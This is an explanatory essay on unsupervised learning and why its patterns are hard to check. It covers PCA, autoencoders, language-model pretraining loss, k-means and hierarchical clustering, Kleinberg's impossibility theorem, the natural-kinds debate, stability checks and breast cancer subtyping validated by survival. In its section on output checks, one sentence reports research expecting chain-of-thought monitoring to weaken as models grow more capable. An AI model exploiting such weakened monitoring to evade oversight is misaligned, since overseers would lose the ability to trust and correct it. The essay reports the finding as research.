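# Unsupervised learning and the black-box problem: why discovered patterns are hard to check against human judgement

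## Learning without labels, and what makes a model a black box

Unsupervised learning is machine learning on data without labels. A label is an answer that a person or an outside measurement has attached to an example, such as "cat" for a photograph or "malignant" for a tissue scan. Biologists use unsupervised methods to sort tumours into subtypes, social scientists use them to find themes in archives too large to read, and technology companies use them to train language models. Someone then has to decide whether the patterns these methods produce mean anything.

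Supervised learning, the more familiar kind, starts from labelled examples. An algorithm given ten thousand photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" adjusts itself until its guesses match the labels. Researchers can easily test it by running it on another thousand labelled photographs held back from training and counting the mistakes. If it gets 960 right, its accuracy is 96%, and anyone with the same photographs can repeat the count. Some labels may be wrong, and the photographs may not represent cats and dogs in general, but how often the algorithm agrees with the labels can still be measured objectively.

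Without labels, an algorithm may still sort the same photographs into groups. It might separate cats from dogs, indoor pictures from outdoor ones, or young animals from old, and nothing in the photographs marks one of these splits as correct. Someone who wanted cats separated from dogs can call the indoor-outdoor split a failure only by using a label that the algorithm never had.

The algorithm has an *objective* instead of an answer key. The objective is a number, chosen by people, that the algorithm makes as small or as large as possible. The grouping method k-means, for instance, minimises the sum of the squared distances between data points and the centre of their group. Other methods find the direction along which the data vary most, rebuild the data as accurately as possible from a summary, or predict a missing piece.

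### A direction in the data

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data spread out most. For example, suppose four people's heights and weights deviate from the average by (-2,-2), (-1,-1), (1,1) and (2,2), in convenient units. Each person is a point on a plane. A direction is a pair of numbers $(a, b)$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, and a person's position along it is $a$ times their height deviation plus $b$ times their weight deviation. PCA chooses $a$ and $b$ to maximize the sum of the squared positions.

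In this group everybody's height and weight deviate by the same amount, so the sum is

$$(a+b)^2 \times (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 10\,(a+b)^2.$$

The direction of height alone, (1, 0), scores 10. The direction (0.71, -0.71), which would pick out people who are tall for their weight, scores 0 because the group has none. The highest-scoring direction, (0.71, 0.71), scores 20 and places the four people at about -2.8, -1.4, 1.4 and 2.8. The squares of the eight original numbers also add up to 20, so one number per person keeps all the information in the original two.

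The algorithm outputs only these numbers. A person looks at them, sees tall, heavy people at one end and short, light people at the other, and names the direction "size". The name is reasonable, but the algorithm did not supply it. If the four people are two children and two adults, "age" fits the eight numbers just as well. (The sign is also arbitrary, since (-0.71, -0.71) scores 20 too but runs from big to small.) To test "age", somebody would have to collect birth dates, which are labels.

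In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman attribute the large number of unsupervised methods to the lack of a direct measure of success, which makes effectiveness "a matter of opinion". Anyone can still check the arithmetic and confirm that 20 is the maximum, but people can disagree about whether the direction of greatest spread was worth finding and what to call it.

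### Rebuilding the input

PCA also works as compression. It keeps one number per person and rebuilds height and weight from that number. The direction (0.71, 0.71) gives the smallest total squared error, which is zero in this case. Keeping height alone would lose 10 of the 20. An autoencoder has the same aim but uses a neural network.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The weights start out random. A training algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would help or hurt the objective, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats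 this thousands or millions of times. No one sets the weights by hand or decides what each unit will do.

After training, the weights are fixed, but the numbers that the units compute, called *activations*, change with each input. The list of activations at a given layer is the network's *representation* of the input, and researchers compare inputs by comparing these lists. If two photographs have nearly the same list, every later layer receives nearly the same input for both, though a person may not find the photographs alike.

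An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a short list of activations, and a decoder, which turns that list back into something the size of the input. Training minimizes the difference between the input and this reconstruction, usually squared and summed. The input serves as its own target, so nobody has to label anything. The network has to find a pattern because the list is shorter than the input. If the list were as long as the input, the network could copy every number and reconstruct the input perfectly without learning anything.

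For the four people, the autoencoder needs only one number in its middle layer. The encoder can output the average of height and weight, $z$, and the decoder can output $(z, z)$ with no error. An encoder that outputs $z^3$ does equally well if its decoder takes the cube root first. An autoencoder that can only multiply by constants and add finds the same line as PCA. A more flexible one can reach the same score in many ways, so the objective does not determine which encoding it learns.

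### Predicting the next word

A model can also learn without labels by guessing hidden parts of the data. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the penalty for the guess is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The average penalty across all tokens in the text is the *loss*, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Training lowers this average over an enormous body of text.

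Researchers call this *self-supervised* learning because the data already contain the targets, such as the word "chocolate" in the text. It counts as unsupervised learning in the broad sense because no person had to provide the answers.

The training text does provide a kind of answer key, since it records which word came next, but not whether the sentence was true or what the network had to learn to guess well. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) works out that a model able to represent any function would get a perfect training score by reproducing the frequencies in its training data. If "I really like" occurs a thousand times and "chocolate" follows it thirty times, the ideal probability is 3%.

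Most long passages occur only once in the training data, and a model that met the training objective perfectly would give probability 1 to the word that followed each of them. Such a model would be a huge lookup table, with no entries for passages that never occurred. But people mostly use language models on new passages, where the training objective alone does not determine the answer. The answer also depends on the network's design and the course of its training, in ways that nobody specified.

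Large language models get most of their training this way, though this is less clearly true than it was in 2023. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. OpenAI scaled up pretraining a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward score guides changes to its weights. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods used after pretraining: finetuning on worked examples, finetuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

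Sources disagree about how much the later stages contribute. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* relies on a 2025 finding that common forms of post-training mostly make a model more likely to give a useful answer on the first try, and do not fundamentally extend what it can reason out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives the later stages far more credit, arguing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must have come from outside pretraining, since the company's pretraining scores barely changed in those almost three years. The two views may be closer than they look. If, as Raschka says, pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it, then a model can improve a great deal while its knowledge stays about the same.

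### Secret, or too complicated

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs one can observe but whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Being hidden and being too complex are quite different conditions.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a five-term formula that it keeps secret. The formula is a black box to the applicants only because they can't see it. If the bank published it, anyone could see why one application failed and another passed. Many language models are secret in this sense, because the company lets customers send and receive text but doesn't release the weights.

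A model can remain too complex to understand even after it is published. Suppose a company releases a language model with ten billion weights. Anyone with the hardware can run it, repeat every multiplication and get the same output, but they cannot say why the model produced that output rather than another. A single token takes roughly two operations per weight, or about twenty billion in total. A reader doing one operation a second would need more than six centuries to reproduce the result, and would still be unable to explain it. The weights in the PCA example made sense because there were only two, and each belonged to a named quantity. In a large network, nearly every weight connects one unnamed unit to another. The units themselves are often hard to name, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

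Developers are hardly better off than the public in this respect. OpenAI has access to its models' weights, yet its chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI mostly harnesses the product of a "less interpretable process", the training of a predictor on a very large corpus. Pachocki's earlier essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) has a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand".

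A lack of labels and opacity are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. A network trained on labelled X-rays is opaque, but a hospital can still count its mistakes by comparing its outputs with the diagnoses. PCA uses no labels, but people can inspect all of its weights when they debate interpretations such as "size" and "age". With a large autoencoder or a language model, people have neither labels to check whether a pattern is the right one nor a way to read off how the network arrived at it.

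### What there is to check

A person who wants to check such a model can look at its score on the objective, at its outputs or at its internals.

The score is exact and takes little computation. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The remaining doubts about this result are ordinary technical ones rather than matters of opinion. Mowshowitz mentions a change in how the models split text into tokens, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out set is small.

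It is harder to say what the models learned as their loss fell. Raschka points out that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but marvels at how closely the two still correlate. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the finished model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and to be an honest assistant.

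In an *output check*, people examine only what a model produces. They might mark a language model's answers to questions, or compare an autoencoder's copy of a photograph with the original. Output checks work on secret models as well as public ones, and they use outputs that people can judge. However, they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and a good answer does not show how the model reached it. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, is also an output. Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

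An *internal check* examines a model's activations or weights, or changes them to see what happens. It requires access to the model, so most outsiders can't do it when the model is kept secret. The check is quick in the four-person autoencoder. Raising the middle number from 1 to 2 changes the rebuilt person from (1,1) to (2,2), which is both taller and heavier. In large networks, researchers alter many activations together or train a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. Somebody still has to interpret the result, because a number that changes height and weight together might stand for size or age.

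Internal checks can also distinguish models that look identical from outside. The autoencoder that stores $z$ and the one that stores $z^3$ both reconstruct the same four people with zero error. But raising the middle number from 1 to 2 in the network that stores $z^3$ moves the rebuilt person only to about (1.26, 1.26).

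## Clustering: why the data alone do not fix the right groups

A clustering algorithm sorts data points into groups so that points in the same group are more alike than points in different groups. The best known is k-means, whose objective, or cost, is the sum of squared distances to the group centres. The user chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2018), in *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior*, describe the usual procedure:

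1. Place k centres, for instance on k data points picked at random.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move every centre to the average position of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

Suppose someone measures four beans. The first coordinate is how many millimetres longer a bean is than the shortest one, and the second is how many grams heavier it is than the lightest. The beans sit at (0,0), (0,1), (3,0) and (3,1), the corners of a rectangle. With k = 2, splitting left from right separates the short beans from the long ones. The centres are (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), every bean is 0.5 from its centre, and the cost is

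$$4 \times 0.5^2 = 1.0.$$

Splitting top from bottom separates heavy beans from light ones. Every bean is then 1.5 from the centre of its group, and the sum of the squared distances is $4 \times 1.5^2 = 9$. The five other ways of making two groups give 6.7 or 10, so the left-right split has the smallest sum.

k-means does not always find it. If the starting centres are the two short beans, (0,0) and (0,1), then the bean at (3,0) is nearer to the first and the one at (3,1) is nearer to the second. The centres move to (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), no bean changes group after that, and the algorithm stops at a cost of 9. Starting from the two long beans has the same result. Since there are six possible starting pairs, a random start goes wrong a third of the time. Users therefore run k-means from many starts and keep the cheapest result.

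Restarts do not help with the choice of unit. If the same person records length in centimetres, the first coordinates change from 0 and 3 to 0 and 0.3. The left-right split still has a sum of squared distances of 1.0, because all of it came from weight. The sum for the top-bottom split is now $4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.09$, so the best grouping of the same beans has switched from short versus long to light versus heavy.

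Analysts often try to avoid this by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that no measurement dominates because of its unit. For the four beans, this turns the rectangle into a square, and the objective equals exactly 4 for both splits. The data and the objective no longer determine a single answer. This is a failure of *identifiability*, which also occurs inside neural networks. Somebody has to decide how many millimetres should count as much as a gram, because the four points do not contain that information.

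### Groups that are not there, and groups cut in two

k-means returns k groups even when the data have none. Take six points evenly spaced along a line, at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. With k = 2 the algorithm's best answer is the lower three and the upper three, and with k = 3 it is three neighbouring pairs. The cost cannot show which k is right, because it falls whenever k rises: 17.5 for one group, 4 for two, 1.5 for three, and so on down to zero for six.

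*Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) describes a common remedy, the elbow method, which picks the number of groups, k, at which the cost drops by the largest factor. On the six points, the cost drops by a factor of 4.4 between one group and two, and by at most 2.7 at the later steps the method considers. It would therefore pick two groups, even though the points are evenly spaced in a row. It could not have picked one group, because its definition excludes k = 1.

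k-means can also cut through a group that people would see at once. Put eight points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The only gap wider than 1 lies between 5 and 7, but splitting there costs 18. Moving the point at 5 over to join 7 and 8 lowers the cost to 14.7, and this is the best that k-means can do with two groups. As *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out, the method heavily penalises large distances within a group and takes no account of gaps between groups.

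*Hierarchical clustering* starts with every point as a group of its own. The algorithm merges the two closest groups, then the next two closest, until only one group is left, and records the merges as a tree. The user has to choose how to measure the distance between groups. *Single linkage* uses the distance between the nearest members of two groups, while *complete linkage* uses the distance between the farthest. On the eight points, single linkage joins everything from 0 to 5, and joins 7 with 8, before it merges these two groups. Cutting the tree just below that last merge gives the two groups a person would pick out by eye.

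If the points are houses along a road and the council wants two bus stops, k-means is better because it keeps houses close to their stop. If they are places where a biologist found frogs, and a river runs between 5 and 7, single linkage is better. A tree also saves the user from fixing k in advance. For example, a tree built from animal photographs might separate cats from dogs near the top and breeds lower down. But the tree still depends on the units of measurement. Single linkage first joins beans of equal length when length is in millimetres, and beans of equal weight when length is in centimetres.

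### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Perhaps all this only means that k-means and single linkage are poor methods and that a better one is still to be found. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, wrote down three properties that one might expect of any good method and proved that none can have them all. The theorem covers methods that take the distances between points and return a single partition, meaning a division of the points into non-overlapping groups. The properties, usually called axioms, are:

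- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- *Richness*: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same group move closer together, and points in different groups move further apart, the method returns the same groups as before.

Scale invariance only guarantees that the grouping stays the same when a change of unit affects all distances equally. Changing the unit of length alone stretches the rectangle of beans in one direction, and k-means then splits the beans the other way, even though it is scale-invariant.

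The axioms contradict each other. Richness requires that some set of distances makes the method put each point in its own group. Every pair of points is then in different groups, so by consistency the result stays the same if any of these distances grow. Any other set of distances can be multiplied by a number large enough to make each one larger than every distance in the first set, so the method must again put each point in its own group. By scale invariance, it must have done so before the multiplication too. The method therefore puts each point in its own group whatever the distances are, which violates richness.

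One might object that nobody needs a method that can leave every point alone. Excluding that partition does not help once there are four points, A, B, C and D. Suppose a method can return the two pairs AB and CD, and can also return the pair AB with C and D separate. By consistency, it must return each of these partitions whenever the distances within its groups are small enough and those between its groups are large enough. Say that at most 1 is small enough and at least 10 is large enough. Place A and B 0.01 apart, C and D 1 apart, and all other pairs 100 apart, and the method returns two pairs. After multiplication by ten, C and D are 10 apart, A and B are still only 0.1 apart, and the method has to separate C from D. Scale invariance forbids that change. (Other thresholds only change the numbers.)

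Any two of the theorem's axioms can hold together. As Kłopotek and Kłopotek recount, Kleinberg demonstrated this by varying when single linkage stops merging groups. Stopping at k groups violates richness. Never merging across more than a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and never merging across more than a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. The theorem does not show that data have no groups or that clustering is useless.

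Fixing k also removes the contradiction. In *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, Bosagh Zadeh and Ben-David (2009) replace richness with the requirement that a method can return every partition into k groups. They show that single linkage then satisfies all the axioms. They also identify properties that only single linkage has, and offer these as a guide to when to use it. One of their examples is a collection of folk tales that people have copied repeatedly, where a chain of small changes may link two very different versions. k-means violates the consistency axiom even with k fixed.

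### Doubts about consistency

Most replies to Kleinberg question the consistency axiom. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, draw a dataset with six clear groups and then move the groups, in a way that the axiom allows, until they form three tight pairs. The six groups are still as good as before, but three groups now describe the data better. Consistency would force a method that returned the six groups at first to keep returning them.

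Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022), in *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy*, give a numerical example of a similar case. They drew points from eight bell-shaped distributions and ran k-means for different values of k. A rule much like the elbow method gave eight groups. They then moved the eight groups apart as the axiom permits. Splitting the data into two groups had accounted for 49.5% of the spread before the move and accounted for 78.2% afterwards, and the same rule now gave two groups. They conclude that the axiom is counterintuitive whichever algorithm one uses.

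Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the impossibility arises largely from asking for a function that returns a partition. They instead propose axioms for *quality measures*, which score an existing partition. One of their measures divides each point's distance to its nearest centre by its distance to the second-nearest, then averages the results. Consistency now requires only that the permitted changes do not worsen a partition's score, even if another partition improves more and overtakes it. This change allows all the axioms to hold at once.

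This removes the contradiction, but many measures satisfy the axioms, so the user must now choose among them. Ackerman and Ben-David give some that suit compact groups around a centre and another that suits chains of neighbouring points. Cohen-Addad and colleagues object that the weaker axiom does not require the best partition to remain the best. They propose keeping Kleinberg's consistency but applying it only when the best number of groups, as chosen by the elbow method, stays the same. Single linkage satisfies this version for all data, but they prove that k-means does so only under strong conditions: every point must be more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own, and no group may be more than one and a half times as large as another.

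*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) adapts all three axioms to methods that output a tree instead of a partition. Richness now requires that the groups of any partition can appear in the tree. Consistency requires that those groups remain when distances shrink within them and grow between them, though new subgroups may also appear. In the example with A, B, C and D, the tree can contain both the pair CD and, below it, C and D as separate points, so the method does not have to choose between joining and separating them.

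Infinitely many methods satisfy these axioms. Single linkage does, provided it merges all tied groups at once, but complete linkage, average linkage and other standard variants do not. No single method that satisfies the axioms finds all the groups that the others find, and many pairs of these methods find groups that cannot fit into one tree. However, the methods in any finite collection agree on every group that is separated widely enough, meaning that the largest distance inside the group is a small enough fraction of the smallest distance from a member to a point outside it. The required fraction depends on the methods in the collection.

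This agreement is probably the most useful part of the result for people with real data. If a group is far enough from everything else, the choice among these methods doesn't matter for that group. But the theorem assumes someone has already chosen the distances, and a user who needs a single partition still has to decide where to cut the tree.

### Do clusters correspond to anything in nature?

Whether a partition is right may depend on what the researcher wants it for. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) distinguishes *realist* aims from *constructive* ones. Researchers with a realist aim want to discover groups that exist in the world, as when a biologist wants to know how many species of beetle live in a forest. Those with a constructive aim want to divide the data for a practical purpose, as when a company splits its customers into five segments for five advertising campaigns.

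Even when researchers want to find real categories, the data alone do not determine the right groups. People can usually divide the same objects into real categories in many ways, and a real category need not form a cluster. In Hennig's example, men and women answer an attitude survey alike, so the answers do not separate them. The researcher also has to know how the real groups would show up in the data. Hennig considers k-means unsuitable for finding species because it penalises large distances within a group, while a species may vary a great deal in size and live over a wide area. Researchers should say what kind of group they are looking for and why their method suits it, so that others can criticise the choice. Hennig does not conclude from these difficulties that clustering is arbitrary.

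In 2023 David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg debated in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* whether clustering can find *natural kinds*, groupings, such as the chemical elements, that reflect the structure of the world rather than human interests. Watson argued that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms or something very similar. He did not claim that natural kinds are whatever a clustering algorithm would find under ideal conditions, because some kinds might be impossible to compute. He also allowed for more than one correct grouping, since two groups may be right for someone asking about species and four for someone asking about breeds.

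One objection to clustering is that it returns only what the user put in, since the user supplies the measurements, the distance and often k, and the algorithm works out the consequences. Watson anticipated this objection and gave three replies. First, working out the consequences can be valuable in itself, because computers can search enormous datasets and find patterns that nobody expected. He compares the objection to calling the printing press redundant because scribes could have copied the same bibles by hand. Second, users cannot in practice get whatever result they like. Someone could invent a strange distance that yields a desired grouping, but critics would notice, and most researchers use one of a few simple distances. Third, researchers rarely rely on clustering alone. Cancer researchers, for example, check whether patients in different clusters survive for different lengths of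 time.

Sterkenburg accepted all three as defences of clustering in general, but argued that they do not support the claim about natural kinds. If a grouping is natural only when the user has chosen a natural distance, then the choice of distance explains why it is natural. If survival data persuade people that a cluster is a kind of disease, then the evidence comes from that later test. In supervised learning, theorems guarantee under stated conditions that a method will predict well on new data. Sterkenburg pointed out that clustering has no comparable guarantee, and cited Kleinberg's theorem as evidence that no ideal clustering function exists. So there is no theoretical reason to think that an algorithm's choices, once it has its distances, favour natural groupings.

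Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, reports Watson's reply that the choice of distance measure and the checks made afterwards are part of the algorithm. Watson argues that supervised learning also depends on somebody choosing what to minimise, and that if all such choices lie outside the algorithm, very little remains inside it. He restates his claim to be that clustering is an essential part of any effort to identify natural kinds. He also argues that clustering does have criteria of success, including stability and generalisation to new data.

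The bean example supports Sterkenburg's view that the algorithm alone does not identify natural groups. The same k-means procedure split the beans into short and long in one unit and into light and heavy in the other. If one of these splits is natural, nothing in the procedure's four steps explains why. Watson would count the unit as part of the algorithm, but that broadens the term without helping anyone choose the unit. The example does not refute Watson's restated claim, since a component can be essential without being sufficient, but that claim is much weaker than the claim that clustering finds natural kinds. HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment on the debate, similarly concludes that algorithms construct clusters and somebody else has to identify them with natural kinds.

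Mollema thinks both sides go too far. He argues against Sterkenburg that whether something is a natural kind is an empirical question, not a property of an algorithm, so the lack of an ideal clustering function proves little. An imperfect method can still help scientists approximate the boundaries between kinds. He objects that Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is broad enough to cover almost any mental process that resembles clustering. He also doubts that everyday human grouping finds natural kinds. People use the word "water" for many liquids that contain much besides H₂O, because it is useful to do so. Mollema would therefore drop the word "natural" and say only that people identify kinds by something like clustering.

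### Stability as a check

Stability, one of the two criteria that Watson named, is something researchers can measure without labels. The idea is that a grouping should not depend on which particular points happened to be in the sample. Levine and Domany, in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, introduced an early version, which clusters resampled copies of the data and looks for groupings that keep coming back. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the general procedure. For each candidate k, the researcher draws many random subsamples, clusters each one into k groups, and measures how much every two results disagree. If $C_1, \dots, C_B$ are the results from $B$ subsamples and $d$ is the disagreement between two of them, the instability is the average

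$$\text{Instab}(k) = \frac{1}{B^2} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{b'=1}^{B} d(C_b, C_{b'}).$$

A simple choice for $d$ is the share of points that two groupings place differently. Group names are arbitrary, so the researcher first matches the groups in whichever way gives the fewest differences. Calling the short beans "group 1" in one run and "group 2" in the next does not count as a disagreement. The short-long split and the light-heavy split disagree on two beans out of four whichever way the groups are matched, so $d$ is 0.5. When two subsamples only partly overlap, the researcher can compare the results on the points they share.

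von Luxburg illustrates the reasoning with four round clusters arranged in a square. With k = 2, some samples give a horizontal split and others a vertical one. With k = 5, the algorithm has to cut one of the four clusters in two, and which one it cuts varies with the sample. Only k = 4 gives nearly the same answer every time, so the lowest instability picks out the right number.

Very small subsamples may no longer contain the structure the researcher is looking for, and if the subsamples are nearly as large as the full dataset, every grouping looks stable. Instability also tends to rise with k even when the data have no groups. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling each measurement separately among the data points, which breaks up any clusters, and dividing the instability of the real data by that of the shuffled data. In von Luxburg's experience this correction often made no difference,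 and she knew of no convincing study that compared the many versions of the stability procedure.

A grouping that changes from sample to sample is a poor basis for any conclusion, but a stable grouping can also be wrong. Suppose the data contain three clusters, two of them close together and the third far away. With k = 2 and enough data, a version of k-means that always minimizes its objective will put the two close clusters together every time, so the result is stable even though the number of groups is wrong. The four clusters in a square gave unstable results at k = 2 only because their symmetry made two different splits equally good. In von Luxburg's example, stability therefore shows that one grouping scores clearly better than the alternatives on the k-means objective, not that it matches the true groups.

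The unit of measurement creates the same difficulty. Suppose 400 beans are split evenly among tight clusters around the original four points. With enough restarts, k-means with k = 2 will separate short beans from long ones in practically every subsample if length is in millimetres, and light from heavy just as reliably if it is in centimetres. Four groups are stable in both units. A merchant who wants to sell light and heavy beans at different prices has no use for the short-long split, however stable it is.

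## Breast cancer subtypes: groups tested against survival

Watson's example of a check from outside the data was cancer patients' survival, which researchers have used on breast cancer for more than twenty years. Breast tumours that look alike under a microscope can respond differently to the same treatment. In 2000, Perou and colleagues from Stanford University and Norway tried to sort such tumours by gene activity. *Decoding Breast Cancer*, a review from December 2025, still traces the current subtypes to this work.

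A gene is active when the cell copies it into messenger RNA, and a microarray measures this RNA for thousands of genes at once. The team measured 8,102 genes in 65 tissue samples from 42 people, so each sample was a point with 8,102 coordinates instead of the two that each bean had. They sampled 20 tumours twice, before and after about 16 weeks of chemotherapy, and sampled two others along with a lymph node metastasis from the same patient.

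The team first applied hierarchical clustering to the 1,753 genes whose activity varied most. For 15 of the 20 tumours sampled twice, the two samples were side by side in the tree, and each of the two metastases was beside its primary tumour. A tumour's pattern of gene activity was therefore usually recognisable even after months of chemotherapy.

But many of these genes reflected something other than the cancer cells. Some were more active in samples with a lot of fat, and others in samples with many immune cells. One set, which included c-Fos and JunB, typically became active when a sample had been handled for a long time after surgery. Grouping samples by handling time would reflect a real pattern in the data, but it would not help a doctor.

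To get rid of such patterns, the team looked for genes whose activity varied little within a tumour but differed between tumours. For example, a gene qualifies if its activity is 5.0 and 5.2 in two samples of one tumour and 1.0 and 1.1 in two samples of another, but not if it is 5.0 and 1.0 in two samples of the same tumour. This left 496 "intrinsic" genes. The team selected them without using diagnoses, but it did use the knowledge of which samples came from the same tumour, which is a kind of label.

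With the intrinsic genes, 17 of the 20 pairs ended up together. That is weak evidence for the new tree, because the team had chosen the genes for exactly this property. It is more reassuring that a second list, which shared only a quarter of its genes with the first, gave similar groups. The tree had two large branches, which mostly separated tumours with the oestrogen receptor from tumours without it. Within them the team named four groups:

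- *Luminal* tumours had high activity in genes typical of the cells that line the inside of the milk ducts, including the gene for the oestrogen receptor.
- *Basal-like* tumours had high activity in genes typical of the ducts' outer layer of cells.
- *HER2-positive* tumours had high activity in the gene HER2 (also called Erb-B2) and its neighbours on chromosome 17.
- *Normal breast-like* samples resembled the three samples of healthy breast tissue that the team had included.

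The team also stained the basal-like tumours with antibodies against proteins found in basal cells, and all six tested positive for at least one. Doctors at the time classed both basal-like and HER2-positive tumours as "oestrogen receptor negative", but the team suggested that they might be distinct diseases. The staining supported a biological difference but could not show whether it affected patients' outcomes.

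### Survival curves and the log-rank test

In 2001 Sørlie and much of the same team divided the luminal group further and compared how long patients in each group lived. Patients with basal-like tumours had poor survival, and survival also differed between the luminal groups. The clustering had used no survival data, so these differences were not built into the groups.

Comparing survival is harder than comparing two averages, because many patients are still alive when a study ends and others drop out. A *survival curve* deals with this by counting each patient only while researchers can observe them. It starts at 100% and, at each death, drops by the fraction of patients then under observation who died.

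Suppose group P has five patients. Three die, after one, two and four years. Another moves abroad after three years, and the last is still alive when the study ends after six. The first death takes the curve from 100% to 80%. The second patient to die is one of four remaining, so the curve drops by a quarter, to 60%. By year four only two patients are under observation, so the third death halves the curve, to 30%. Group Q also has five patients. One dies after five years and four are alive at the end, so its curve only drops to 80%.

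The *log-rank test* estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. At each death, it takes the share of patients under observation who belonged to group P. If the group made no difference, this share would be the probability that the death fell in group P. The shares at the four deaths are 5/10, 4/9, 2/7 and 1/6, which add up to 1.40 expected deaths in group P. There were actually three. The test squares the difference and divides it by the variance $V$, which is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the four shares $p$:

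$$\frac{(O - E)^2}{V} = \frac{(3 - 1.40)^2}{0.84} \approx 3.1.$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise roughly 8% of the time if the groups did not differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With ten times as many patients in the same pattern, a hundred in all, the curves would look the same but the p-value would be below one in a million. So a tiny p-value can come from a modest difference among many patients.

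Researchers measure the size of the difference with the *hazard ratio*, which is the rate of deaths or relapses in one group divided by the rate in another. *PAM50 gene signatures and breast cancer prognosis* reports on 1,311 tumours from a large chemotherapy trial. The log-rank p-value for differences in recurrence between the subtypes was 0.0001. The hazard ratios relative to luminal A were 1.50 for luminal B, 1.66 for basal-like and 1.70 for HER2-enriched tumours.

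The subtypes clearly predicted recurrence in this trial. But the confidence intervals for the last three ratios overlap almost completely (for example, 1.16 to 1.93 for luminal B and 1.28 to 2.16 for basal-like). On this measure alone, dividing tumours into luminal A and everything else might predict recurrence nearly as well as using four subtypes. A better reason to keep the other three separate is that basal-like and HER2-enriched tumours came back much more often than luminal ones in the first three years and less often after that.

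### Five researchers reading the same trees

Before comparing survival, researchers have to cut the clustering tree and decide which subtype each branch represents. *Microarray-based class discovery for molecular classification of breast cancer* (Mackay, Weigelt and colleagues, 2011) measured how much this step depends on the person reading the tree. The team clustered 779 tumours from three public datasets, using five intrinsic gene lists, and compared the subtypes that five breast cancer researchers assigned.

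Some agreement would occur even if everybody guessed. The researchers therefore used a *kappa* score, which is 0 for the agreement expected from guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If $P$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the number of categories,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/c}{1 - 1/c}.$$

With the luminal tumours kept as one group, agreement ranged from 70.8% to 76.1%. Guessing among five categories would give 20% agreement, so the kappa scores are 0.635 and 0.701. There were only four subtypes, but the published scores fit five categories, presumably because the observers could also leave a tumour unclassified. By convention, a kappa of at least 0.61 counts as substantial agreement and at least 0.81 as almost perfect.

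Agreement was worse when the observers had to divide the luminal tumours into A, B and C. With this division, none of the five gene lists gave a kappa of at least 0.61 in all three datasets. Of the individual subtypes, only basal-like and HER2 reached 0.81. Mackay and colleagues concluded that assigning subtypes from these trees is subjective.

All five observers had the same trees, so the clustering algorithm did not cause their disagreement. The disagreement does affect the survival test, because two researchers who draw the line between luminal A and luminal B in different places will compare different groups of patients and may get different p-values from the same data.

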